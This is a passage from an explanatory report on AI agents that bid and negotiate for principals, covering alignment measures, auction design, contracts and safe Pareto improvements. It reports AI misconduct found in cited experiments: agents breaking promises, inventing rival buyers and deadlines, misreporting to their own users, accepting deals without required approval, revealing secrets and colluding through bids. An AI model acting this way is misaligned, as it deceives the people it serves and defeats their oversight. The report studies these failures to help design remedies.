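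To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first shift and rescale the payoffs, so that two sets of numbers expressing the same preferences become identical. They then take

IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between the agent's and the principal's payoffs).

In the car example, the distance is the largest gap on any outcome. For the first car, this gap is 4/3, which occurs when it alone takes the beach road, so its alignment is 1/3. The second car's alignment is 5/6.

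The AI drivers that stayed on a crowded road when the other was almost empty score zero on the capability measure because they chose the worse of two options.

### Why no single measure is enough

Agents that are each perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with their own principals can still produce a terrible result. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents earn their principals $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, its principal gets nothing and the other principal gets $100. Each agent does better for its principal by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so two perfectly faithful agents earn their principals $1 each.

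Giving the agents similar preferences is not enough either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount from $2 to $100. Both receive the lower amount, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. The players' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they largely agree about which outcomes are good. But each gains by naming a dollar less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name $2.

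Sourbut and colleagues construct games whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but in which agents can end up with almost nothing if each falls slightly short of its best move.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' average loss, compared with the best outcome available to them:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × [sum over i of M_i(1 − IA_i)] + r × [(w_0 − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w_0)] + R.

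Here n is the number of principals, M_i is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The first term is the loss from misaligned agents. In the second term, w* is the agents' best average payoff, w_0 is their payoff in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is their worst payoff when each makes mistakes of the size its capability allows. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'.

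The last term, R, covers agents that cooperate but give the principals different weights than the principals' own total does. It can appear even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal. On the shared computing budget, for example, Paliskara and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 agents spread results across users more evenly than Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT agents did. Somebody has to decide whether an even spread is better than a higher total.

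In the prisoner's dilemma above, the agents are aligned and make no mistakes, so only one part of the formula remains. The limit is $99 − $1 = $98, which is exactly what each principal loses.

Collective alignment has its own formula, which limits the gap between the best available outcome and an imaginary one where everyone gets their favourite result. Even skilled negotiation cannot achieve that imaginary outcome when two people want the same appointment.

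Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied each measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, and they attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the limits became less precise.

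They also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play. Capability was much harder to estimate than alignment, because it requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but didn't. Watching agents only when they work alone reveals nothing about how well they work together. This limitation applies to any test of a single agent, although random games may not resemble real markets.

### Where a badly stated goal belongs

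In the wasteful two-slot auction, each agent responds perfectly to the other, so their individual capability is 1. If we exclude bids below value, this is their worst equilibrium, so their collective capability is 0. It would be 1 in the equilibrium with no waste. The framework does not fit exactly, because it needs a finite payoff for every outcome and an autobidder treats a broken limit as infinitely bad.

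The same bids can count as a failure of cooperation or of individual alignment, depending on what the advertisers really wanted. If they wanted as much value as possible within their limits, their agents were perfectly aligned and the whole loss is a failure of cooperation. If they wanted profit, their agents were misaligned, even though the agents followed their instructions exactly.

A badly stated goal belongs under individual alignment, because the framework compares what the agent pursues with what the principal wants, whoever caused the difference. But it helps to divide the difference in two. Since the framework measures misalignment as a distance,

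distance(real interest, agent) ≤ distance(real interest, stated goal) + distance(stated goal, agent).

A faithful agent reduces the last distance to zero, but training the agent to be more obedient won't reduce the other one. Google's August change created the last distance for advertisers that had meant their target as a ceiling, because the software stopped treating the number as they had intended.

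Two of the earlier cases fit the framework less well. In the first, misalignment can help the principal, as when Row raised its payoff from 2 to 3 by deliberately misinforming its agent. The theorem allows this because it only limits how large the loss can be. The second is the meta-game, in which principals respond to one another's choice of agents. Sourbut and colleagues say they do not focus on these responses.

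The framework also measures results by the principals' average payoff, which does not change when money moves from one principal to another. When the weaker agent in Project Deal sold a bike for $27 less, the seller had reason to complain, but the buyer gained what the seller lost, so the average stayed the same.

### What negotiators can do that autobidders cannot

An autobidder makes many small purchases under fixed rules to meet a numerical goal. It can't explain itself to a rival or propose a different arrangement, as a negotiator can. A negotiator can also refuse a deal, consult its principal, give way on one issue to gain on another, or sign a contract.

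Negotiators have a basic protection because they can refuse a deal. Advertiser 2 in the two-slot auction could not stop advertiser 1 from taking slot B, but a sale between two people needs both to agree. A competent agent that knows what its principal stands to gain will therefore never leave the principal worse off than with no deal, though people outside the deal don't have this protection.

Side payments could remove some equilibrium losses. Suppose advertiser 2 pays advertiser 1 $20 to stay out of the auction for slot B. Advertiser 1 keeps slot A for free and makes $120 instead of $10. Advertiser 2 wins slot B at an auction price of zero and makes $80 instead of nothing.

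However, advertiser 1's value maximizer would refuse the offer. It would win $100 of value instead of $110, and it considers money only to stay within a limit that it already meets. Being able to bargain helps only if the agent's goal includes the gain. The seller's revenue would also fall from $100 to nothing, and competition law generally forbids such agreements between rival bidders. A three-way negotiation with the seller could find a deal that all three preferred.

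Contracts matter when one side has to act before the other. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested them in a board game for two AI agents. Each agent scores 20 points for reaching a goal square and 5 for every chip it has left. An agent must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a coloured square, but one agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. They can promise to use their chips for each other's moves, and can break those promises.

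Across six models, agents broke an average of 32% of their promises when payment was due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate contracts before the game. In one version, a program enforced the terms. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language and an AI judge decided at each move whether it applied.

| | No contract | Enforced by a program | Ordinary language |
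|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents finish, when each needs the other's help | 61% | 79% | 46% |

Across all boards, the programmed contracts raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards in the table, agents with ordinary-language contracts did worse than agents with no contract. Both kinds of contract covered only about 2.6 of the four squares the agents needed per game, so they still had to trade. With an ordinary-language contract, they proposed about half as many further trades, often because they thought the contract had already settled the matter.

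A third version let the agents promise each other points for reaching the goal. These side payments were often lopsided. On 39% of the boards where one agent could finish alone and the other needed help, only one agent received anything. An enforced contract can therefore prevent a broken promise without producing an even split.

The models in this experiment were well behind current ones. Most played each board only once, and each played against a copy of itself. Better models would probably draft more complete contracts, but the problem the contracts address would remain, because an agent that pays first always risks that the other won't pay later.

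### What could make negotiation worse

Private information creates a loss that better bargaining can't remove. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of how trading rules have changed, treats this as a limit on every market design. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved it in 1983 for one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no trading procedure can meet all of these conditions:

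- a sale happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- honesty is each side's best policy;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

In the textbook case, each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Even the best possible procedure then misses every sale that would create less than $25 of value, and so loses about 16% of the possible gains. That figure is an average for one simple case, so it isn't comparable with the worst-case loss of 50% in the auctions. But the loss would remain even if both agents were faithful and bargained perfectly.

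This problem is smaller in large markets with clear rules. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs trade by making random offers. When the rules prevented loss-making trades, the programs captured nearly as much of the available value as human traders did. A good market can therefore make up for very unsophisticated agents, but two agents bargaining in private don't have that help.

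Conversation also allows deception. An autobidder sends a number to the auction and cannot tell a rival that another buyer is waiting. AI negotiators have invented rival buyers and deadlines, and some have misled their own users. Wyse and colleagues note that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect.

Vague goals are harder to correct than a badly chosen target CPA. A florist can lower the target and watch what happens, but someone looking for a home may not know they care about natural light until they visit ten houses. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish what people can't express from what an agent misunderstands. They expect better models to reduce the misunderstandings, but the limits on what people can express may persist.

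Errors do more harm when decisions are rare. An autobidder's expensive clicks can average out against cheap ones over a week, and the advertiser can adjust the target before the next week. A person who sells a house once in ten years has no other sales to offset a bad one and no second attempt. But a single sale also gives a rival's learning agent little to learn from, so the tricks that worked in long series of auctions should be less effective. Shahidi and colleagues add that an AI agent could draw on experience from millions of transactions, giving an occasional seller some of a professional's advantage.

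### The case that agents make bargaining cheap

Shahidi and colleagues make the optimistic case. Finding a trading partner, comparing prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers all take time. These *transaction costs* prevent many deals that would benefit both sides. AI agents could do most of this work at very little cost, so people could bargain over things that are not worth the trouble today. An agent could start negotiating a summer holiday rental a year and a half in advance and continue for months.

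The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain why firms exist. In 1960 he argued that if people could bargain without these costs, they would reach an efficient arrangement no matter who first held the legal rights. On this view, many of the losses described so far occur because nobody found it worthwhile to make the deals that would have prevented them.

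Cheap agents could also make better market rules practical. Some matching procedures require every participant to rank hundreds of options, which few people would do by hand. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which online workers described the tasks they liked in a few sentences. An AI model used those descriptions to rank many tasks, and its rankings were more accurate than the workers' own rankings of fewer tasks.

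The supply-contract negotiations offer some support, since the agents nearly always reached a deal and, leaving aside the cost of delay, captured most of the possible profit.

Private information is a serious objection because a buyer still has a reason to understate what the item is worth to them, even when their agent can send a thousand messages for a cent.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, raise the possibility that an agent also serves what they call *shadow principals*, such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser, without its user knowing. Bargaining could then become cheaper while the user gets a worse deal. Google has a conflict of this kind because it both runs ad auctions and supplies bidding software.

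They also ask whether there will be an arms race for better agents, which would favour people with more money and skill. If individual negotiation replaces a common market price, people may spend money on bargaining power that creates no value. In Project Deal, a stronger agent moved the price in its user's favour, which gives some reason to worry, but the effects nearly cancelled when both sides had one. Paying for a more capable model wouldn't always help, since one of the most capable models in Liang and Xu's experiment was the worst seller against other companies' models.

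Shahidi and colleagues themselves warn that cheap agents can overcrowd a market. Once an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, each applicant gains by sending more, and some employers already receive several times as many as before. Employers then find it harder to identify the best candidates, which hurts the applicants too. Making it easier for an applicant and an employer to bargain doesn't solve this, because the applicants would have to agree among themselves to send fewer, and each would still gain by breaking that agreement.

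## Changes to instructions, agents and market rules

The easiest remedy is a better instruction, because a principal can change it without anyone else's consent. An advertiser that sets an average target may buy its last conversions at a loss, as happened with the $16 conversions in the discussion of Google's August change. It can prevent this by telling the software what one more conversion is worth.

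### Stating what one more sale is worth

The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes a *hybrid objective* that uses this information. The software maximizes

value − λ × payment,

where value is in dollars and λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the software is a profit maximizer. At λ = 0 it is a value maximizer and needs a separate limit to stop it from overspending. In between, it treats each dollar spent as a cost of λ dollars, so in a second-price auction with no other limits it bids the value divided by λ.

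Suppose a language school earns $60 from each new student before advertising costs. It can get ten students at $20 each, ten at $50, ten at $70 and ten at $100.

| Instruction | Most it pays for one student | Students | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | $60 | 20 | $700 | $500 |
| λ = 0.8 | $75 | 30 | $1,400 | $400 |
| Target CPA of $60 | No fixed limit | 40 | $2,400 | $0 |

With the target, the software buys all 40 students because they cost exactly $60 on average. With λ = 0.8, the school gives up $100 of profit for ten more students, which might suit a school with new classrooms to fill. The school can still set a budget, which lowers the software's bids if the money would otherwise run out.

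The same objective would prevent the waste in the two-slot auction. Advertiser 1 paid $100 for a slot worth $10 to it, a purchase that raises value − λ × payment only if λ is below 0.1. But some waste is still possible if advertisers choose different values of λ. An advertiser with λ = 0.5 bids twice its value, so it can take a slot from a profit maximizer that values the slot almost twice as much.

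The case for this instruction is theoretical, and it depends on a number that many firms don't have. Aggarwal and colleagues note that advertisers can struggle to express value in money. The school would have to lower its $60 to account for students who would have enrolled anyway. Stating the figure is also risky if the platform can raise its reserve prices.

### What a negotiator needs to know

A negotiating agent needs instructions that state the worst terms its principal would accept and how much of one term the principal would give up to improve another. Someone selling a camera could tell the agent the lowest price they would take, and how much less they would accept from a buyer who collects it today rather than next week. If the answers are $220 and $15, the agent should prefer $250 today to $260 next week.

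People can also show an agent what they want through their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between lotteries and then described their preferences in writing. One AI agent received the choices and another the description, and the researchers compared each agent's predictions with the participant's actual choices. A firm could test its negotiating agent in a similar way before a real deal by holding back some of its past decisions and asking the agent to predict them.

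An agent also needs to know when to ask for approval. The camera seller might let it accept any offer of $300 or more, forbid anything below $220, and require approval in between. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents with such instructions in simulated negotiations over refunds, bills, deposits and sales. Sometimes the principal tightened the limits midway, and sometimes the right outcome was no deal.

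A simple rule-based program reached the correct outcome without breaching its duties 92% of the time. Seventeen AI models with downloadable weights did so between 6% and 75% of the time. In 48% of the agreements the models reached, the agent breached at least one duty, for example by accepting an offer without the required approval or revealing a secret. Liu tried better prompts and a safeguard in the code on one model, and neither helped much. Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so the strongest current agents may do better.

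Telling an agent the lowest acceptable price creates another risk, because the agent may reveal it. When Liu added one sentence to the rule-based program's messages that disclosed this price, the program's share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. The simulated opponent always exploited the disclosure, which Liu describes as harsher than how today's AI negotiators behave. Still, some of the models revealed the price in as many as 80% of negotiations.

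Asking the principal works only if the agent reports accurately. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported something to its user in 46% of negotiations, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents also distorted what users told them. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. A platform could guard against misreporting by showing the user the other side's offer next to the agent's summary.

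Frequent consultation can also cost the group money. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people, participants preferred an AI that only advised them, but groups gained the most when the AI acted alone. People who received advice often ignored the AI's offers or changed them, usually to make them more cautious. An approval range like the camera seller's avoids some of this by letting the agent handle clearly good offers alone.

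### Reserves and boosts

No instruction would have helped Advertiser 2 in the two-slot auction, but the platform could have changed the rules. Advertiser 1 could afford to overpay for slot B because slot A was free. Suppose the platform sets each advertiser's reserve price at 80% of its estimated value for the slot. Advertiser 1 then pays $80 for slot A and can't also pay $100 for slot B, since the two slots together are worth only $110 to it. Advertiser 2 gets slot B, and total value rises from $110 to $200.

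The platform takes most of that value. It collects $160 to $180 in total ($80 for slot A and $80 to $100 for slot B), up from $100. The two advertisers keep $20 to $40, which is still more than the $10 they had before.

An *additive boost* changes the ranking instead. The platform adds c times each advertiser's estimated value to its bid, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With c = 1, advertiser 1's bid of $110 for slot B counts as $120 and advertiser 2's bid of $100 counts as $200. Advertiser 2 wins and pays $20.

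With exact estimates, Aggarwal and colleagues report that boosts reduce the price of anarchy to at most

(c + 2) / (c + 1).

This is 1.5 for c = 1 and 1.1 for c = 9. As c grows, the bids matter less and the platform's own estimates determine almost the entire outcome.

Both rules need estimates because the platform cannot tell an advertiser's value from its autobidder's bid. Advertiser 1, for example, bid 11 times what each slot was worth to it. If the platform knows only that each value is between its estimate and that estimate divided by γ (gamma), reserves or boosts alone can lower the price of anarchy to 2 − γ, and using both lowers it to 2/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.8, these are 1.2 and about 1.11.

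If the estimates are too high, a reserve may exceed what an advertiser can pay, and the slot may go unsold or go to somebody who values it less. The platform also earns more from higher reserves, so advertisers have reason to want someone else to check its estimates.

### Auctions with a lottery

A randomized auction can reduce waste without any estimates. When the two highest bids are close, it sometimes gives the slot to the second-highest bidder, which makes a guaranteed win more expensive.

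Suppose the auction picks the winner by coin toss whenever the higher bid is less than twice the lower one. If advertiser 2 bids $100 for slot B, advertiser 1 gets a half chance by bidding over $50 and a certain win by bidding $200. A truthful pricing rule charges the average of those two thresholds, $125, for the certain win. Advertiser 1 can't afford that, so it bids for the coin toss instead. The expected total value is $155, halfway between the wasteful result and the best one.

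For two bidders, Aggarwal and colleagues report a price of anarchy of about 1.9 for a truthful auction of this type and about 1.8 for one where winners pay their own bids. Their 2024 survey lists as an open problem whether a randomized auction can stay strictly below 2 for any fixed number of bidders. The improvement is small, and the lottery reduces value when the highest bidder should have won. If two profit maximizers bid their true values of $100 and $60, the coin toss loses $20 of value on average.

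### Protecting individual advertisers

A high total can still leave one advertiser with nothing. Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice*, asked how much of its value in the best allocation an advertiser is sure to keep. Suppose the advertiser bids k times its values, with k above 1, and the platform sets each reserve between β (beta) times the true value and the true value itself. In second-price and VCG auctions, the advertiser keeps at least this fraction:

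1 − [(1 − β)/(k − 1)] × (rivals' value in the best allocation / its own).

The advertiser keeps at least 40% if k is 2, β is 0.8, and its rivals' value is three times its own. More accurate reserves, with β at 0.9, raise this minimum to 70%. The guarantee holds as long as everyone stays within their return limits, even if the market isn't in equilibrium.

The guarantee is much weaker for small advertisers. If a firm has 5% of the market's value, its rivals' value is 19 times its own, so with the original numbers the formula gives a negative fraction and guarantees nothing. Deng and colleagues tightened the guarantee by counting only the rivals that could take the slots the firm should win, which helps if the firm competes in a small niche. They also proved that, with equally accurate estimates, no truthful auction that treats bidders alike can beat the original guarantee in every market.

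### Prices that balance supply and demand

Platforms can also make it safer for advertisers to report their limits honestly. In *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, Liu, Shen and Wang (2026) propose that the platform collect budgets and return targets, then calculate a price for each slot at which demand equals supply. If several advertisers are tied at that price, the platform divides the slot among them.

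Suppose a florist with a $60 budget and a chocolate shop with a $40 budget both want the same 100 clicks, each worth $2 to either of them. The price is $1 per click, and the florist gets 60 clicks. If the florist reports a budget of $50, the price falls to 90 cents, but the florist gets only about 56 clicks. A value maximizer therefore does better by reporting its true budget.

Liu and colleagues prove this for budgets and return targets in general. They also show that the mechanism earns at least half the revenue the platform could have earned by knowing everyone's limits. The result is the same as in first-price auctions with uniform bidding. The software can learn the right bids just from whether it wins.

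But honesty may not be best for a florist that cares about profit. In the example, it makes $60 with an honest report and about $61 with the false one. The mechanism also assumes that the platform knows what every slot is worth to every advertiser, and that no advertiser could buy everything within its limits.

### Agreements that leave neither principal worse off

Sometimes both principals would prefer to avoid a clash between their agents but can't agree on a settlement because each expects to win. In a *safe Pareto improvement*, they jointly change their agents' instructions so that neither principal can end up worse off, however the agents would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with the example of two countries that send representatives to settle a dispute over an oil-rich desert.

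Each representative can demand the desert or give it up, and can bring an army or not. Bringing an army is always better for the side that does it, so both bring one. If both then demand the desert, there is a war.

The countries could instead tell their representatives to come unarmed but treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

| | Result with armies | What the representatives are told it is worth | Real result without armies |
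|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give it up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and in every other case nothing changes. The countries don't need to predict what their representatives will do or agree on who deserves the desert.

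Each country must be able to see the other's instructions and rely on them, and each set of instructions must apply only if the other country's match. Otherwise one country could secretly send an army. Both must also expect their representatives to ignore any option that is always worse than another, and to play two games the same way if they differ only in their labels. An AI agent might fail the last condition if its choices depend on the problem's wording.

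It may be hard to verify that an agent is pursuing an altered goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore use promises that outsiders can check afterwards. The parties, or their agents, commit to carrying out a particular real outcome for each possible result of a hypothetical version of the game, and then play that version. A court could check whether they kept the commitment without inspecting anyone's software.

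Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments between the parties. In randomly generated two-player games, payments made improvements larger and more often available. They also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift gains from one party to the other. In one example, the first player receives the whole gain and the second is exactly as well off as before.

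Software agents could also keep their usual strategies and switch to a better outcome only when those strategies conflict, an approach that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation. Suppose two agents are dividing $100 and each insists on $60, so neither gets anything. They could agree that if this happens, each receives the $40 that the other's demand would have left.

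But this fallback makes it safer to demand more. If one agent raises its demand to $80, it still gets $40 after a clash, while the other gets only $20. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, lists this among the reasons that parties might refuse such agreements. An agent could offer the fallback only to opponents that haven't raised their demands because of it, but it would have to know what they would have demanded without the fallback.

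### Checking the results

Principals need a benchmark for judging outcomes, and the number of completed deals is a poor one. In *PrefBench* (2026), AI models selling to simulated buyers closed over 99% of their deals but made far less profit than a simple rule that lowered the price in steps. Three of the models almost always settled in the first round.

The company that supplies the agent shouldn't be the only one to choose what the agent's results are compared with. Liang and Xu took their equilibrium benchmark from earlier research and did not give the agents that strategy. Most real markets have no such benchmark, but a florist could use a lower target in half of its delivery areas for a month and compare profits with the other half. The results would reflect some of its rivals' reactions.

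Replaying a negotiation with a different agent can show whether the original agent was at fault. Liu's simulated opponent follows fixed rules, so any difference in the result comes from the agent being tested. A human or AI opponent may respond differently each time, so a single replay is weak evidence. Running several copies of the same market, as in Project Deal, gives a fairer comparison.

Tests of single agents can miss problems such as the crowding on the two servers, so a buyer of negotiating software should test many copies together, then add other companies' agents and some that lie. The buyer should repeat these tests after every model update. If a group does badly, team leads and clearer instructions, which helped some teams in *Worse Together*, may be enough to fix it.

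These tests should also count effects on people outside the group. Competition between two shops might normally bring a bicycle's price down to $60. If their agents agree to charge $90, both shops could gain while every buyer pays $30 more. Their agreement could qualify as a safe Pareto improvement, since the definition covers only the players, in this case the shops.

An auditor could run the market with and without messages between the sellers' agents to see whether the messages raise prices. But agents can collude through their bids alone, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's auction for two ad slots, so the auditor would also have to compare prices with what independent bidders would have paid.
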